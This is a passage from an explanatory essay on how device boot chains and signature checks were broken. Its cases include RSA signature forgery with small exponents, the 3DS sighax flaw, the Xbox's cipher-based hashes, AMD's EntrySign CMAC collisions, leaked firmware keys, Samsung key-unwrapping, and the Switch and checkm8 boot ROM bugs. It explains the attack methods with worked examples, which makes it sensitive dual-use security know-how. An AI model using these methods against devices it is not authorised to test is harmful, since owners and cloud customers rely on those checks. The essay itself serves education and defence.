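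In 2006 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some software read the block from the left and stopped once it had found the hash, without checking whether anything came after it. If e is 3, this lets an attacker forge a signature without knowing anything about the private key. The attacker writes the correct beginning, fills the rest of the block with digits that make the whole number a perfect cube, and uses the cube root as the signature.

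As a small decimal example, suppose that a device expects a twelve-digit number that begins with 731 and ignores the other nine digits. The cube root of 731,000,000,000 is about 9,008.2, so the attacker rounds it up and submits 9,009 as the signature. The device computes 9,009^3 = 731,189,187,729 and accepts the signature because the result begins with 731. As long as n is larger than this number, taking the remainder changes nothing, so it does not matter how hard n is to factor.

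The attacker needs enough ignored digits to be sure of finding a cube. The difference between two neighbouring cubes has about two thirds as many digits as the cubes. In Bleichenbacher's example with a 3,072-bit key, the cubes are about 3,057 bits long and the difference is about 2,040 bits long, so the attacker needs about 255 free bytes in a block of 384. That leaves 129 bytes for the correct beginning, which takes up only 46 bytes with SHA-1. With a 1,024-bit key, the attacker has only about 43 bytes left for those 46 and has to try many variations of the message. A longer key therefore makes the forgery easier, as *A Decade After Bleichenbacher ’06, RSA Signature Forgery Still Works* (Chau, 2019) points out.

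Other programs checked the end of the block but ignored bytes in the middle. An attacker can exploit this by using a sum, a + b, as the signature. Its cube is a^3 + 3a^2b + 3ab^2 + b^3. The large number a sets the front of the block, the small number b sets the end, and the other terms fall into the part that the program ignores. Old versions of the encryption libraries GnuTLS and OpenSSL had this kind of flaw. Researchers found others in Mozilla's library in 2014 and in python-rsa in 2016.

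Chau and four colleagues tested 15 open-source programs and libraries for such gaps, using symbolic execution to generate the test cases. Six of the 15 were too lenient, and four of those six allowed practical forgeries when e was small. The axTLS library still accepted extra bytes at the end of the block, so Bleichenbacher's original attack worked on it unchanged. It also did not check the name of the hash algorithm. Openswan, which encrypts network connections, did not check the values of the padding bytes.

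The practical danger was smaller than these numbers suggest, because few web certificates still use an exponent of 3, although some tools for encrypted networks require it. The 15 programs were also not a random sample. But they were well known, anyone could read their code, and the attack had been public for over a decade, so there is little reason to expect secret code in a boot ROM to be better.

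Chau blames the habit of parsing, which means picking the decoded block apart to find the hash. ASN.1 is flexible and complicated, so programmers take short cuts, and a good general parser tolerates small errors that a signature check must reject. The safer method is to do what the signer did. The device builds the complete block that it expects, padding included, and compares all of it with the decoded signature. (The comparison has to be the right one. A correct block begins with a zero byte, so strncmp would stop immediately and accept any block that also begins with zero.)

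### The 3DS: a hash compared with itself

Nintendo's next handheld console, the 3DS, used an exponent of 65,537, which rules out the cube-root trick. The boot ROM also used memcmp this time. But Nintendo wrote its own parser for the decoded block, and attackers got past it with a flaw known as sighax. The parser contained three errors, which Scire, Mears and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking the Nintendo 3DS Boot ROMs*, describe:

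- It accepted blocks that begin with 00 02, a type intended for encrypted messages, whose padding can be any non-zero bytes instead of FF.
- It did not require the padding to fill the block.
- It did not check the lengths in the ASN.1 structure. To find the signed hash, it added these lengths to its current position in memory, even if that led outside the block.

The 3DS boot ROM computes the hash of the firmware's header and stores it in memory right after the signature, before it parses the signature. A forged signature with suitable false lengths makes the parser skip past the end of the block and land on that hash. The boot ROM then compares the hash with itself, so the check always passes. One forged signature works for any firmware on all consoles that use the same public key, whereas attackers on the Wii had to adjust each program until its hash began with zero.

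Finding such a signature takes a long search. An attacker without the private key cannot calculate the signature for a chosen block, but can choose a signature and compute the block it produces. If the boot ROM had checked for the exact format, a random signature would have had almost no chance of producing an acceptable block. Because the check was looser, the chance was about one in 2^43, or one in 8.8 trillion.

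Scire and colleagues also reduced the work for each attempt from 17 multiplications, the number needed to raise a number to the power of e = 65,537, to one. They raised a random number r to that power once and called the result k. Multiplying repeatedly by k then gave them blocks of the form k^z, each with the known signature r^z, because (r^z)^e equals (r^e)^z. They also checked the negative of every block, which took only a subtraction and nearly doubled the speed. A few desktop computers and two rented servers with graphics processors needed about nine days to find signatures for all six of Nintendo's public keys, with one success per 8 trillion attempts.

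Scire and colleagues did all this without having seen the code they were attacking. A hacker called derrek had found the flaw in July 2015, after reading out the boot ROM with a precisely timed hardware fault, according to 3dbrew's *3DS System Flaws*. Derrek and others later described the errors in a talk but kept the details secret, so Scire and colleagues looked for a similar parser. They found one in fragments of factory firmware, which Nintendo had deleted but not overwritten and which remained in the flash memory of consoles that people had hardly used. The team made a signature that this parser would accept. The signature failed on the boot ROM, but with a black screen instead of the usual blue error screen. The team concluded that the boot ROM's parser had followed the false lengths into an invalid part of memory, so the computed hash had to be somewhere else. Only 128 positions were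 practical to search, and the team tried each signature they found until one worked.

Someone at Nintendo seems to have noticed the problem before the 3DS went on sale, because the parser in firmware 1.0.0 and all later versions has the strict padding checks that the boot ROM lacks. By then the boot ROM was final, and no update can change it. But 3dbrew notes that Nintendo kept the same boot ROM when it designed the New 3DS, released in 2014. Perhaps nobody connected the firmware fix with the older code, or Nintendo considered a successful forgery too unlikely to justify a new chip.

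It is debatable whether sighax is a cryptographic mistake. Failing to check a length is a typical memory-safety error, which would put it in class (d), and a programming language that checks memory accesses automatically would have prevented it. Chau's team found the same error in axTLS and used a false length to crash the program. But the error is inside the signature check and defeats only that check, and building the expected block instead of parsing the received one would also have avoided it. Building the block is a rule about how to use RSA, so class (b) fits somewhat better.

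### The Xbox: ciphers in place of a hash

A device that decodes the signature and compares hashes correctly can still accept forged software if an attacker can find two programs with the same hash. On the first Xbox, Microsoft twice used an encryption algorithm in place of a proper hash function, and neither attempt worked.

The hidden start-up code had only 512 bytes in which to check the next program, a small bootloader in flash memory. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) explains that, to save space, the code decrypted the bootloader with the cipher RC4 and checked only that the last four bytes had the expected value. This can work with a cipher in which changing any data also garbles everything after it, but RC4 decrypts each byte independently of the others. Once Huang had published the key, anyone could change all of the bootloader except the last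 four bytes, and the Xbox would still accept it.

Microsoft had apparently started with a suitable cipher. Its build tools accidentally left an older version of the start-up code in the flash memory of the consoles it sold. That version used RC5, in which, according to Steil, a change to the data also affects the decryption of later data. The engineers seem to have replaced RC5 with RC4 without realising that the check depended on this property.

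After Huang's break, Microsoft threw away thousands of finished chips and made new ones with a new key and a separate hash. Only a few bytes were free, so the engineers built the hash from the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), a cipher. Hackers read out the new code within days of getting the new consoles, and found that they could change certain pairs of bits without changing the hash.

The reason lies in how TEA uses its key. When engineers turn a cipher into a hash in this way, they feed the data in where the key would normally go. TEA repeatedly adds one 32-bit word of the key to one number and another word to a second number, and then combines the two sums with xor, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Flipping the top bit of a word flips only the top bit of its sum, because the carry drops off the end. If an attacker flips the top bits of both words, both sums change in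 the same place and xor cancels the changes. (Steil describes the two bits as numbers 16 and 31 of a single word, but TEA's equations put them at the top of two neighbouring words.)

The hackers used this weakness to change the destination of a jump in the bootloader without changing the hash, so the console jumped straight to their own code in flash memory. Steil notes that a well-known textbook by Bruce Schneier warns against using TEA as a hash, and suspects that the designers had searched the internet for a tiny cipher. Microsoft did not pay for a third version of the chip, so the flawed hash remained in all later consoles.

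The Xbox hackers did not need the mistake in the hash, which makes the console weaker evidence for the importance of cryptographic mistakes. When a check failed, the start-up code was supposed to stop the processor by running off the end of its memory. That would have worked on the AMD processor Microsoft had first planned to use, but the Intel processor it chose instead continued at address zero, where an attacker could place a jump to other code. This error was also present in the new chip, and it let people start their own software without exploiting the hash.

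### EntrySign: a message authentication code as a hash

AMD made a similar mistake in its Zen processors. Processors carry out some complicated instructions by running small internal programs called microcode. AMD corrects errors in these programs with signed patches, which the computer loads each time it starts. In September 2024 five researchers at Google reported to AMD that they could write their own patches and make the processor accept them. They named the flaw EntrySign.

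Each patch comes with an RSA public key and a signature. The processor hashes the key to make sure that it is AMD's, and hashes the patch to check the signature. As Google explains in a write-up quoted by Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, AMD used CMAC for both hashes. CMAC is a MAC built from the cipher AES, with a secret key K. If the data consists of 16-byte blocks M_1, M_2 and so on, CMAC starts with C_0 = 0 and computes for each block

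C_i = E_K(C_{i−1} xor M_i)

where E_K means encryption with K. The last C is the result. (CMAC also mixes a value derived from K into the last block, but anyone who knows K can calculate that as well.)

Someone who does not know K cannot predict any of these values. Someone who knows K can calculate all of them and can also run the encryption backwards, which is written D_K. Suppose that an attacker changes some blocks near the start, so that the chain reaches a different value, C'_{i−1}. The attacker then replaces the next block with

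M'_i = D_K(C_i) xor C'_{i−1}

When the processor combines this block with C'_{i−1}, the two copies of C'_{i−1} cancel and leave D_K(C_i). Encrypting that gives C_i, the same value as in the genuine data, so the final result is also the same if all later blocks are unchanged. The attacker only needs a place where 16 meaningless bytes do no harm.

This also works with numbers from 0 to 15 and the toy cipher E(x) = 7x + 3 (mod 16). The genuine data is 5, 9, 2.

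1. C_1 = E(0 xor 5) = E(5) = 6.
2. C_2 = E(6 xor 9) = E(15) = 12.
3. C_3 = E(12 xor 2) = E(14) = 5, which is the result.

An attacker wants the data to begin with 8 instead of 5. Encrypting 8 gives C'_1 = E(8) = 11. The next encryption must have 15 as its input to produce 12 again, so the attacker chooses 15 xor 11 = 4 as the second block. The forged data 8, 4, 2 then produces 5, the same result as the original data.

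A real hash function has no key that would let anyone undo a step this way. AMD's processors were vulnerable in both places where they used CMAC. The researchers made new public keys with the same CMAC value as AMD's own. An attacker can keep altering an RSA public key until its modulus is easy to factor, which reveals a matching private key. The researchers also made patches with the same CMAC value as something AMD had really signed, so they could reuse the old signature.

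### The example key

All of this requires K. Every processor has to contain K to check a patch, so K was a global key. Google's researchers thought it safe to assume that someone would eventually extract it, for example with an electron microscope or by measuring power use. Other researchers have since shown that this was realistic. *The Angry Path to Zen* (Kollenda, 2025) describes reading the built-in microcode out of a Zen 1 chip with an electron microscope.

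The Google team recognised the key from an old Zen 1 processor as the example key from SP 800-38B, the document in which the US standards agency NIST explains CMAC. NIST prints the key so that programmers can test their code. AMD had used it until at least Zen 4.

Solar Designer argues that using the example key, which attracted a lot of ridicule, was not the real error. The researchers seem to have had the key before they noticed where it came from, so any other fixed key would have led to the same result. AMD's engineers probably did not think that K needed to be secret, which would make a tested key from a standard a sensible choice. They would have been right about HMAC, which is built from a hash function and is still as good as that hash when everybody knows the key. They may have expected the same of CMAC. Solar Designer also suggests that the chip may already have had circuits for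 AES but none for a hash function such as SHA-256. If so, AMD's reason resembles Microsoft's on the Xbox, where the engineers needed a hash but only had room for a cipher.

This explanation is persuasive, though it rests on guesses about what AMD's engineers were thinking. It also means that hiding K better would only have delayed the break.

### What EntrySign meant for rented computers

Google's February 2025 advisory, which Solar Designer reproduces, listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as vulnerable, and AMD added Zen 5 in April. The list includes EPYC server processors from the 7001 to the 9005 series. *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Zen 5 desktop and laptop processors are also affected and that a forged patch disappears when the computer restarts.

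Loading a patch requires full administrator rights. On a private computer, someone with those rights can already do nearly anything, so EntrySign makes little difference. It matters much more in confidential computing, where customers run programs on a cloud company's servers without having to trust the company. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts the memory of each customer's virtual machine so that the server's operator cannot read it. It also provides remote attestation, a statement signed by the chip that lets customers remotely check its identity and the software it runs. SEV-SNP exists to protect customers from the operator, just as a console's protection is directed against its owner. But the operator always has administrator rights, and with EntrySign could change how the processor itself behaves.

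Google demonstrated this with a patch that made RDRAND, the instruction that supplies random numbers, always return 4. Heise's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* points out that this weakens cryptography relying on RDRAND, and that Google uses SEV, for example to synchronise passkeys between a user's devices. The published patch also marked each number as invalid so that properly written software would reject it, but a real attacker could leave that out. AMD had received no reports of actual attacks, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

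In December 2024, less than three months after Google's report, AMD sent its customers a fix that replaces CMAC with a custom secure hash function. The flawed check is in the processor's ROM, so the fix must be reapplied at every start. AMD's security processor, a separate small core on the same chip, now installs the new check before the main cores can load any patch. Customers can see in the attestation report whether a server has the fix.

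The repair has been slow to reach everyone because it requires a new BIOS, the start-up software that each computer's manufacturer supplies. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that updating the operating system is not enough. Computers with an old BIOS cannot read patches in the new format, so they miss all microcode corrections released after October 2025. At the end of 2025 Kollenda was still using unpatched machines to run home-made microcode for research. However, AMD could repair processors it had already sold, which Nintendo could not do for boot1 or the 3DS boot ROM.

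### The right hash of the wrong data

AMD also used a sound hash function but applied it to the wrong data. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes this error in the security processor of Milan, the third generation of EPYC processors and the first to support SEV-SNP. The security processor starts before the main cores and produces the attestation reports.

AMD both signed and encrypted some of the security processor's firmware. On Zen 1, the signature covered the decrypted firmware, but on Milan it covered the encrypted firmware. A valid signature on Milan therefore proves that the encrypted bytes come from AMD, but the program that runs also depends on the decryption key. This key is stored, in encrypted form, in flash memory that the server's operator can rewrite. Only an HMAC protects it, and the HMAC's secret is the same in all Milan processors, so someone who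 extracts the secret from one can replace the decryption key on any other.

Genuine firmware decrypted with the wrong key becomes random bytes, which normally crash the processor. But the attacker can try keys until the first four bytes form a jump instruction, which takes about 2^32 attempts, or a few minutes. Controlling a second instruction as well would take 2^64 attempts, which is not feasible, but one jump is enough if it leads to the attacker's own code. The boot ROM copies the main bootloader into memory before checking it, and if the check fails, it loads a backup without erasing the first copy. The attacker therefore supplies malicious code as the main bootloader and genuine AMD firmware as the backup. The main bootloader fails its check, the backup passes, and decrypting the backup with the wrong key turns its first instruction into a jump to the malicious code still in memory.

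AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details, and Shen and Qin were the first to exploit it. AMD had responded by no longer encrypting the firmware and raising its version number. The old firmware still runs on Milan, but the version number limits what an attacker gains from it. Each chip derives its attestation key by hashing a root secret many times, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. Since nobody can reverse a hash, someone who breaks into old firmware cannot calculate the keys of newer versions, and can only sign reports that state the old version.

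This defence was cryptographically sound, but Shen and Qin got around it through an unrelated error. The security processor's firmware could not read the fuses that store the root secret, but it could still write to them. The attacker burns one fuse, restarts the server and checks whether the attestation key has changed. If it has, that bit was 0; otherwise, it was already 1. After 256 rounds the attacker knows the whole secret and can sign reports for any version of the firmware, including versions AMD has not yet released.

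AMD added a hash of the decrypted firmware to the signed header in its Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, so firmware decrypted with the wrong key now fails the check. The original flaw is permanent on Milan because AMD cannot change the boot ROM and the processor cannot reject an old bootloader.

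## Secret keys stored where an attacker can read them

EntrySign and the attack on Milan both depended on a secret that AMD had put into many processors. Someone generates such a key from random numbers, a factory writes it into the device, the device stores and uses it, and the maker eventually retires it because it has leaked or become too old. The maker has to protect the key at every stage, and engineers have made mistakes at each one. With signatures, only the public key or its hash needs to go into the device.

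### Test keys in finished products

Most PCs check their start-up software with UEFI Secure Boot, whose top-level key is the Platform Key. Whoever holds the private half can change the lists of keys the computer trusts, so each manufacturer should generate its own Platform Key and guard the private half. Hundreds of products instead went on sale with keys from American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes start-up software for PC makers to adapt. Many of the keys' certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP". The security company Binarly (2024), which named the flaw PKfail, thinks AMI supplied the keys as examples. AMD similarly used the example key from a NIST document.

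Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 affected products. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, report that the flaw affected around 10% of the firmware Binarly examined. The conference slides *PKfail* (2024) describe a free checking service whose users uploaded 10,095 firmware images, of which 791 (about 8%) contained an untrusted key. People who suspect a problem are more likely to use such a service, but the two samples give similar results.

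A test key does little harm while its private half stays secret, but the private half of one of AMI's test keys became public. Matrosov and Pagani found it in a 2023 leak of files from the manufacturer Aaeon, while TechSpot dates its appearance on the code-sharing site GitHub to 2022. Anyone with that private key could defeat Secure Boot on an affected computer from within the operating system.

Manufacturers could repair PKfail because a PC keeps its Platform Key in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, advises owners to update their firmware and points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the key. By May 2025 Binarly had found no affected devices among those released that year.

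A test key that the factory has burned into a chip is harder to remove. On some Supermicro servers, Matrosov and Pagani found that the bootloader of the management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration, was signed with a key named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". This suggests that the factory had written the key's public half into write-once memory. Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the private key had not leaked and that it guarded test keys as carefully as production keys. The researchers accept the first point but doubt the second, because the production certificates expire sooner and appear to come from a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. Nobody is known to have exploited this mistake, and the test key was still in use when the researchers checked again in 2025.

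### Signing keys that leaked from their makers

Manufacturers also have to store their genuine private keys. Intel's Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a key whose hash the manufacturer has fused into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani describe three leaks of the matching private keys:

- **October 2022:** Someone uploads six gigabytes of firmware material to GitHub, including source code for Lenovo computers. It contains five Boot Guard keys and one other private key, which together affect 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.
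- **April 2023:** A ransomware group breaks into the manufacturer MSI and publishes its files. They include four Boot Guard keys, affecting 116 devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware updates, affecting 57 products.
- **Early 2025:** Binarly learns that a firmware update package for Clevo computers contains two Boot Guard private keys, some copies of them unencrypted. It finds the same keys in use in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

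PC makers buy designs and firmware from each other, so one company's careless leak can expose another's customers, as the last case shows.

A manufacturer would normally replace a leaked key with a new one. With Boot Guard, it cannot easily do this on computers already sold, because the fused hash, which stops attackers from substituting their own key, matches only the old key. In 2025, manufacturers were still releasing firmware that relied on keys from the earlier leaks.

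### The Wii's keys in leftover memory

Nintendo burned the Wii's common key into write-once memory inside the main chip, where it would be very hard for an owner to read. But marcan and bushing list a second copy in IOS, the console's operating system. They also used a pair of tweezers to reach an unencrypted store of all the console's keys in an external memory chip.

1. The Wii can run games made for its predecessor, the GameCube. In this mode it accepted unsigned programs but let them use only 16 of the memory chip's 64 megabytes.
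2. The console did not clear the other 48 megabytes when it entered GameCube mode. It relied on a hardware setting that blocked access to them. According to WiiBrew's *Tweezer Attack*, 12 of those megabytes belonged to IOS, and the rest held data from the main processor.
3. A processor selects a place in memory by setting the voltages on a group of wires called address lines. The hackers bridged some of these with the tweezers, so the chip received a different address from the one the program had requested. The permitted 16-megabyte window now opened onto another part of the memory.
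4. Their program sent the contents to a PC through a socket for game controllers. By moving the window, they could copy all 64 megabytes.

The location of the keys in memory is disputed. Hallowizer (2022), in *Talk:Tweezer Attack*, examined several versions of IOS and found the keys in memory inside the main chip, which suggests that the attack needed another step. Team Twiizers carried out the attack and published the keys, so their account is more credible, though IOS may have changed between versions. In either case, the console left its operating system's data in memory where an unsigned program could find it.

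Nintendo later changed the GameCube mode to overwrite the memory and verify the result. It needed the verification because another hacker had suggested using the tweezers in reverse, to redirect the writes to the 16 megabytes already accessible. According to WiiBrew, the check probably doesn't prevent this, because to catch it the console would have to fill the whole memory before verifying any of it. The code generates its filler with the same NIST example key that AMD later relied on, which was harmless here because the filler did not have to be secret.

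### The Xbox's key on the wire

Microsoft had tried harder to hide the first Xbox's key. An owner could replace the flash memory, or override it through a connection that Steil explains the factory needed, so Microsoft put the real start-up code in a support chip. It left a decoy in flash memory, with a plausible but wrong decryption routine. The real code also never wrote its key to main memory, so nobody could read it there.

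Huang discovered the hidden code after he changed the address in flash memory where the processor should have started and the change made no difference. Opening the support chip would have required an electron microscope. Tapping the main memory meant connecting to 128 data pins, with four adapters at about $600 each. The link between the two support chips was easier to tap because it had only ten signals, laid out in straight lines, and Microsoft had printed labels for some of them on the circuit board. A commercial analyser for this kind of link cost more than $25,000, so Huang built the cheap board described earlier.

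The board recorded data without addresses, so Huang did not know which bytes were the key. A program tried every run of 16 consecutive bytes in the recording as an RC4 key and checked whether the decrypted output looked like random noise. A block of 512 bytes has only 497 such runs, compared with 2^128 possible keys.

### The design or the tapping

Both breaks can fairly be called physical attacks, since they needed light physical work. But they also depended on the key being stored in readable form, which only the maker could have changed.

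For the Wii, the design is the better explanation. Clearing 48 megabytes of memory needs a few lines of code and no extra hardware, and Nintendo later added such code. The key was also exposed in one place despite being safe in another, which is a mistake in handling keys.

The Xbox is a less clear case because every remedy had a drawback. Huang estimated that encrypting the link would raise the power needed to drive it more than tenfold, and a single transmission error could then corrupt a large block of data. A public-key check needed more than 512 bytes. Still, Microsoft chose to send a secret shared by every console over a wire on the circuit board, and relied on students being unable to afford fast electronics. If an attacker instead used an electron microscope to read a key that never left the chip, the physical attack would be the main cause of the break, because the maker had no better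 place to hide the key.

### Samsung: a wrapped key that unwraps itself

On Samsung's Galaxy phones, an attacker could obtain stored keys with software alone. In *Trust Dies in Darkness* (2022), Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool analysed how these phones protect the keys that apps use for logins and payments. The phone's processor has a "Secure World", a separate environment meant to protect its secrets even if an attacker gains full control of Android. The Secure World creates and uses the apps' keys but has little storage, so it encrypts, or wraps, each key and has Android store the result in an ordinary file.

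The Secure World's software makes the wrapping key by mixing a value called a salt with a 256-bit secret that is unique to each phone and that even this software cannot read. On the Galaxy S9, the salt depended only on the state of the phone, some fixed text and two values that the app supplied. All keys belonging to the same app therefore had the same wrapping key.

Storing encrypted keys where an attacker could read them would have been acceptable if the initialisation vector (IV) had never repeated. Samsung used AES-GCM, which generates a stream of random-looking bits from the wrapping key and the IV, then xors it with the data. The same wrapping key and IV always produce the same stream. The Secure World normally generated a random IV but also accepted one from the caller, so an attacker who controlled Android could recover a stored key in two steps.

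1. Read the IV from the file, where it is not encrypted, and ask the Secure World to import a key of the attacker's own, using the same IV and the same app values. If the stream is E, the stolen file contains A = E xor K, where K is the unknown key. The new file contains B = E xor L, where L is the key that the attacker chose.
2. Compute A xor B xor L. The two copies of E cancel, and so do the two copies of L, which leaves K.

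With four-bit numbers, let the stream be 1011 and the unknown key 0110. The stolen file then contains 1101. The attacker imports 0101 and gets back 1110. Combining 1101 and 1110 gives 0011, and combining that with 0101 gives 0110, the unknown key. The attacker never learns the wrapping key and does not need it. (The imported key has to be at least as long as the stolen one.)

Shakevsky and colleagues compared several models and found that the protection had become worse before it got better.

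| Phone | Does each stored key get its own wrapping key? | Can the caller choose the IV? | What the attacker can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S8 | no | no | nothing by this method |
| Galaxy S9 | no | yes | any stored key |
| Galaxy S10, S20, S21 | yes, except in an old format | yes | keys created after the attacker forces the old format |

The newer phones added 16 random bytes to each salt, which made a repeated IV harmless. But Samsung had left in the code for the S8's format, although nothing in Android seemed to use it. An attacker could request the old format by adding one parameter, and a key in that format kept it even when the phone "upgraded" the key after a software update.

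The researchers used the attack on an S10 to copy a key for logging in to a website, then logged in to a demonstration server without the user's confirmation. The phone had correctly certified that the key came from secure hardware, but this did not protect the website because the attacker could already unwrap the key.

The flaws affected about 100 million phones. Samsung fixed both through ordinary software updates, which stopped accepting IVs from outside in August 2021 and removed the old format in October. The researchers also recommend AES-GCM-SIV, a variant that resists this kind of attack even if an IV repeats. An attacker first needed deep access to Android, usually through another bug. But the Secure World exists to protect against attackers with that access, so this is a purer example of a cryptographic mistake than either console.

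### Reports of exposed PlayStation 5 keys

In November 2021 fail0verflow announced that it had obtained the PlayStation 5's symmetric root keys from software. Early reports overstated the discovery. According to a correction in Packet Storm's *Hacking Group Claims It Found Encryption Keys Needed To Unlock PS5*, the private signing keys had apparently not been found and were probably not on the console. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, saw the same problem that he and Shostack had described for smart cards in 1999.

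Someone with these keys can read Sony's system software but cannot sign a changed version. Reading the software still helps an attacker find bugs that encryption would otherwise hide. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2022) estimates that the console's software has about 50 million lines of code and gives a rough average of one security flaw per thousand lines. That would mean 50,000 flaws, though only a few might be exploitable. Fail0verflow did not publish the keys.

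Around the start of 2026, the trade press reported a leak of the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. The evidence is weaker here. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* calls the leak alleged and notes that Sony had made no statement. If the keys are genuine, Sony cannot change them on existing consoles because they are part of the chip, though it could use different keys in new hardware, as TechSpot also suggests. Tom's Hardware expects the leak to help people decrypt and study the bootloader, but says the leak alone does not open the console.

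The next notable attack fits that modest reading, because hackers were still looking for software bugs ten months after the reported leak. In October 2026, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) reported on a video of an apparent kernel exploit, an attack on the core of the operating system. It is unclear whether the keys helped the hackers find this bug.

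### The arithmetic of a class break

Keysight concludes that global root keys are a bad idea. Suppose a maker sells ten million devices and extracting a key from one costs $100,000. If the devices share a global key, one extraction exposes all ten million for one cent each, whereas exposing them all would cost $1 trillion if each had its own key.

By the same calculation, a global key would have to cost far more to extract than a per-device key. A per-device key meets Microsoft's target for the Xbox One if each extraction costs more than $600. If ten million consoles shared one key, extracting it would have to cost more than $6 billion, or more than $60 million if only one owner in a hundred wanted to use the extracted key.

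A global key also gives attackers more chances to compromise every console, because one successful extraction anywhere exposes them all. If 50,000 people try to extract a key and each has one chance in 10,000, five will succeed on average, and the probability that all of them fail is less than 1%. With per-device keys, those five successes would expose only five consoles.

These figures assume that each extraction costs as much as the first, but later ones usually cost less because most of the expense is in working out the method. Huang needed three weeks to develop the Xbox tap, but another copy of the board cost about $50. If every Xbox had had its own key, owners would have had to repeat the soldering on each console. That would have deterred many people, but a repair shop could probably have done it for less than $600. Per-device keys work best when each extraction destroys the chip or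 needs a laboratory.

### Where per-device keys do not help

Per-device keys cannot keep shared data secret. A factory presses millions of identical game discs, and every console must be able to decrypt them. Sony could encrypt its system software separately for each PlayStation 5, but the decrypted software would still be the same on all of them, so someone who extracted one console's key could decrypt the software and publish it. Keysight therefore suggests that Sony might eventually have to vary the software itself from one console to another, but considers this unlikely in the short term.

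Extracting a per-device key can also compromise other devices that trust it. Each Wii signs the saved games it exports with its own private key so that other Wiis will accept them. After marcan and bushing extracted the key from one console, they could sign any saved game. They used it to sign the saved game that exploited the Zelda title, and the attack worked on every Wii.

Each Samsung phone's unique hardware secret stayed hidden. The mistake was in the wrapping method, which the phones shared. An attacker still had to take over each phone separately, but malware can do that without physical access.

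If a manufacturer's private signing key leaks, per-device keys offer no protection, because every device accepts the same signatures. Sony encrypted the PlayStation 3's metldr separately for each console, but this did not stop anyone from using Sony's exposed signing keys, and it made the damage harder to repair.

Per-device keys also don't help if the boot ROM can be made to run other software. The forged signatures for the Nintendo 3DS required no secret from any console. Neither did exploiting a hole in the first Xbox that another hacker, visor, pointed out to Huang. Before decrypting anything, the Xbox's hidden start-up code set up the console's chips by following a list of commands in flash memory. Microsoft had neither encrypted nor signed this list. By changing it, an owner could make the console skip the decryption and run other code directly from flash memory, without needing the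 key that Huang had spent three weeks extracting.

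## Breaks in which the cryptography was correct

Visor got around the first Xbox's key because the console's start-up code acted on unchecked commands before doing any cryptography. Attackers later defeated phones and newer consoles in much the same way. Where they could not find a programming error, they disturbed the processor or tapped its memory. In most of these breaks, the algorithm, the keys and the signature check all worked correctly. These breaks are therefore the strongest evidence against the claim that cryptographic mistakes cause most failures.

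### The Nintendo Switch: a copy without a limit

The Switch runs on Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. If the normal software is missing or damaged, the chip's boot ROM starts a recovery mode, in which a factory or repair centre can load software over USB. The boot ROM accepts only signed commands in this mode, but an attacker can take control before it checks the signature. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, explains how:

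1. The boot ROM has to receive a whole command before it can check the signature. Until then, its memory holds data that an attacker has chosen.
2. While it waits, it also answers routine USB requests. One of these asks for the status of a connection, and the correct answer is two bytes long. Each request also states how many bytes the PC is willing to accept, up to 65,535.
3. The boot ROM should send the smaller of the two amounts. For this request it instead takes the PC's number as the length of the answer and copies that many bytes into a much shorter buffer.
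4. The copy runs past the end of the buffer and over the stack, where the processor keeps the addresses it will return to after each function. Most of the copied bytes come from the unchecked command, which lies right next to the stack, so the attacker decides what the new addresses are.
5. The processor "returns" to the attacker's code and never reaches the signature check.

The programmers knew the rule, because they set the length to two bytes for a similar request about the whole device. Their code also compared the two lengths before sending the answer, but by then the copy had done the damage. The boot ROM had none of the usual defences against these errors, such as non-executable memory, probably because Nvidia wanted to keep the code small.

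The attacker's code runs before the chip hides its keys, so it can read them. This is worse than what most of the signature forgeries achieved, which was to let owners run software without revealing secrets. A better algorithm or a more carefully kept key would not have prevented the break, because the flaw is a memory-safety bug, class (d) under either classification.

Nvidia had planned for errors in the boot ROM. The factory can store small corrections in fuses, and the chip applies them when it starts. Before shipping a device, the factory also burns a fuse that blocks further changes, since an attacker could otherwise use the same mechanism. After that, Nvidia cannot make changes either, so Nintendo could correct new consoles during manufacture but not those it had sold.

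fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* calls the bug "so obvious" that several people had discovered it independently. The team, which had earlier broken the PlayStation 3, reported it to Google because some Android devices use the same chip. It gave the companies 90 days, but somebody else published the bug two days before the deadline. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* reported it on 23 April 2018.

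### checkm8: an address that nobody erased

Apple's boot ROM, called SecureROM, has a USB recovery mode too. On 27 September 2019 a hacker known as axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits the way this mode handles an interrupted transfer. Todesco (2019), in *The One Weird Trick SecureROM Hates*, describes the error:

1. When recovery mode starts, SecureROM reserves a buffer for incoming data. When a transfer begins, it stores the buffer's address in a variable.
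2. If the PC breaks off the transfer and ends recovery mode, SecureROM releases the buffer but does not erase the address.
3. When recovery mode starts again, the PC can send the rest of the interrupted transfer. SecureROM writes it to the old address, although that memory may now have a different use.

Programmers call this a use-after-free. On most Apple chips it did no harm by itself, because SecureROM behaved so predictably that the new buffer landed in the same place as the old one. The attackers needed another bug to move the new buffer, and they found one in the same USB code, which under certain conditions never released its records of unfinished requests. By filling memory with these records, they could push the new buffer elsewhere and get SecureROM to put something more useful in the old place, such as a record containing the address of a function.

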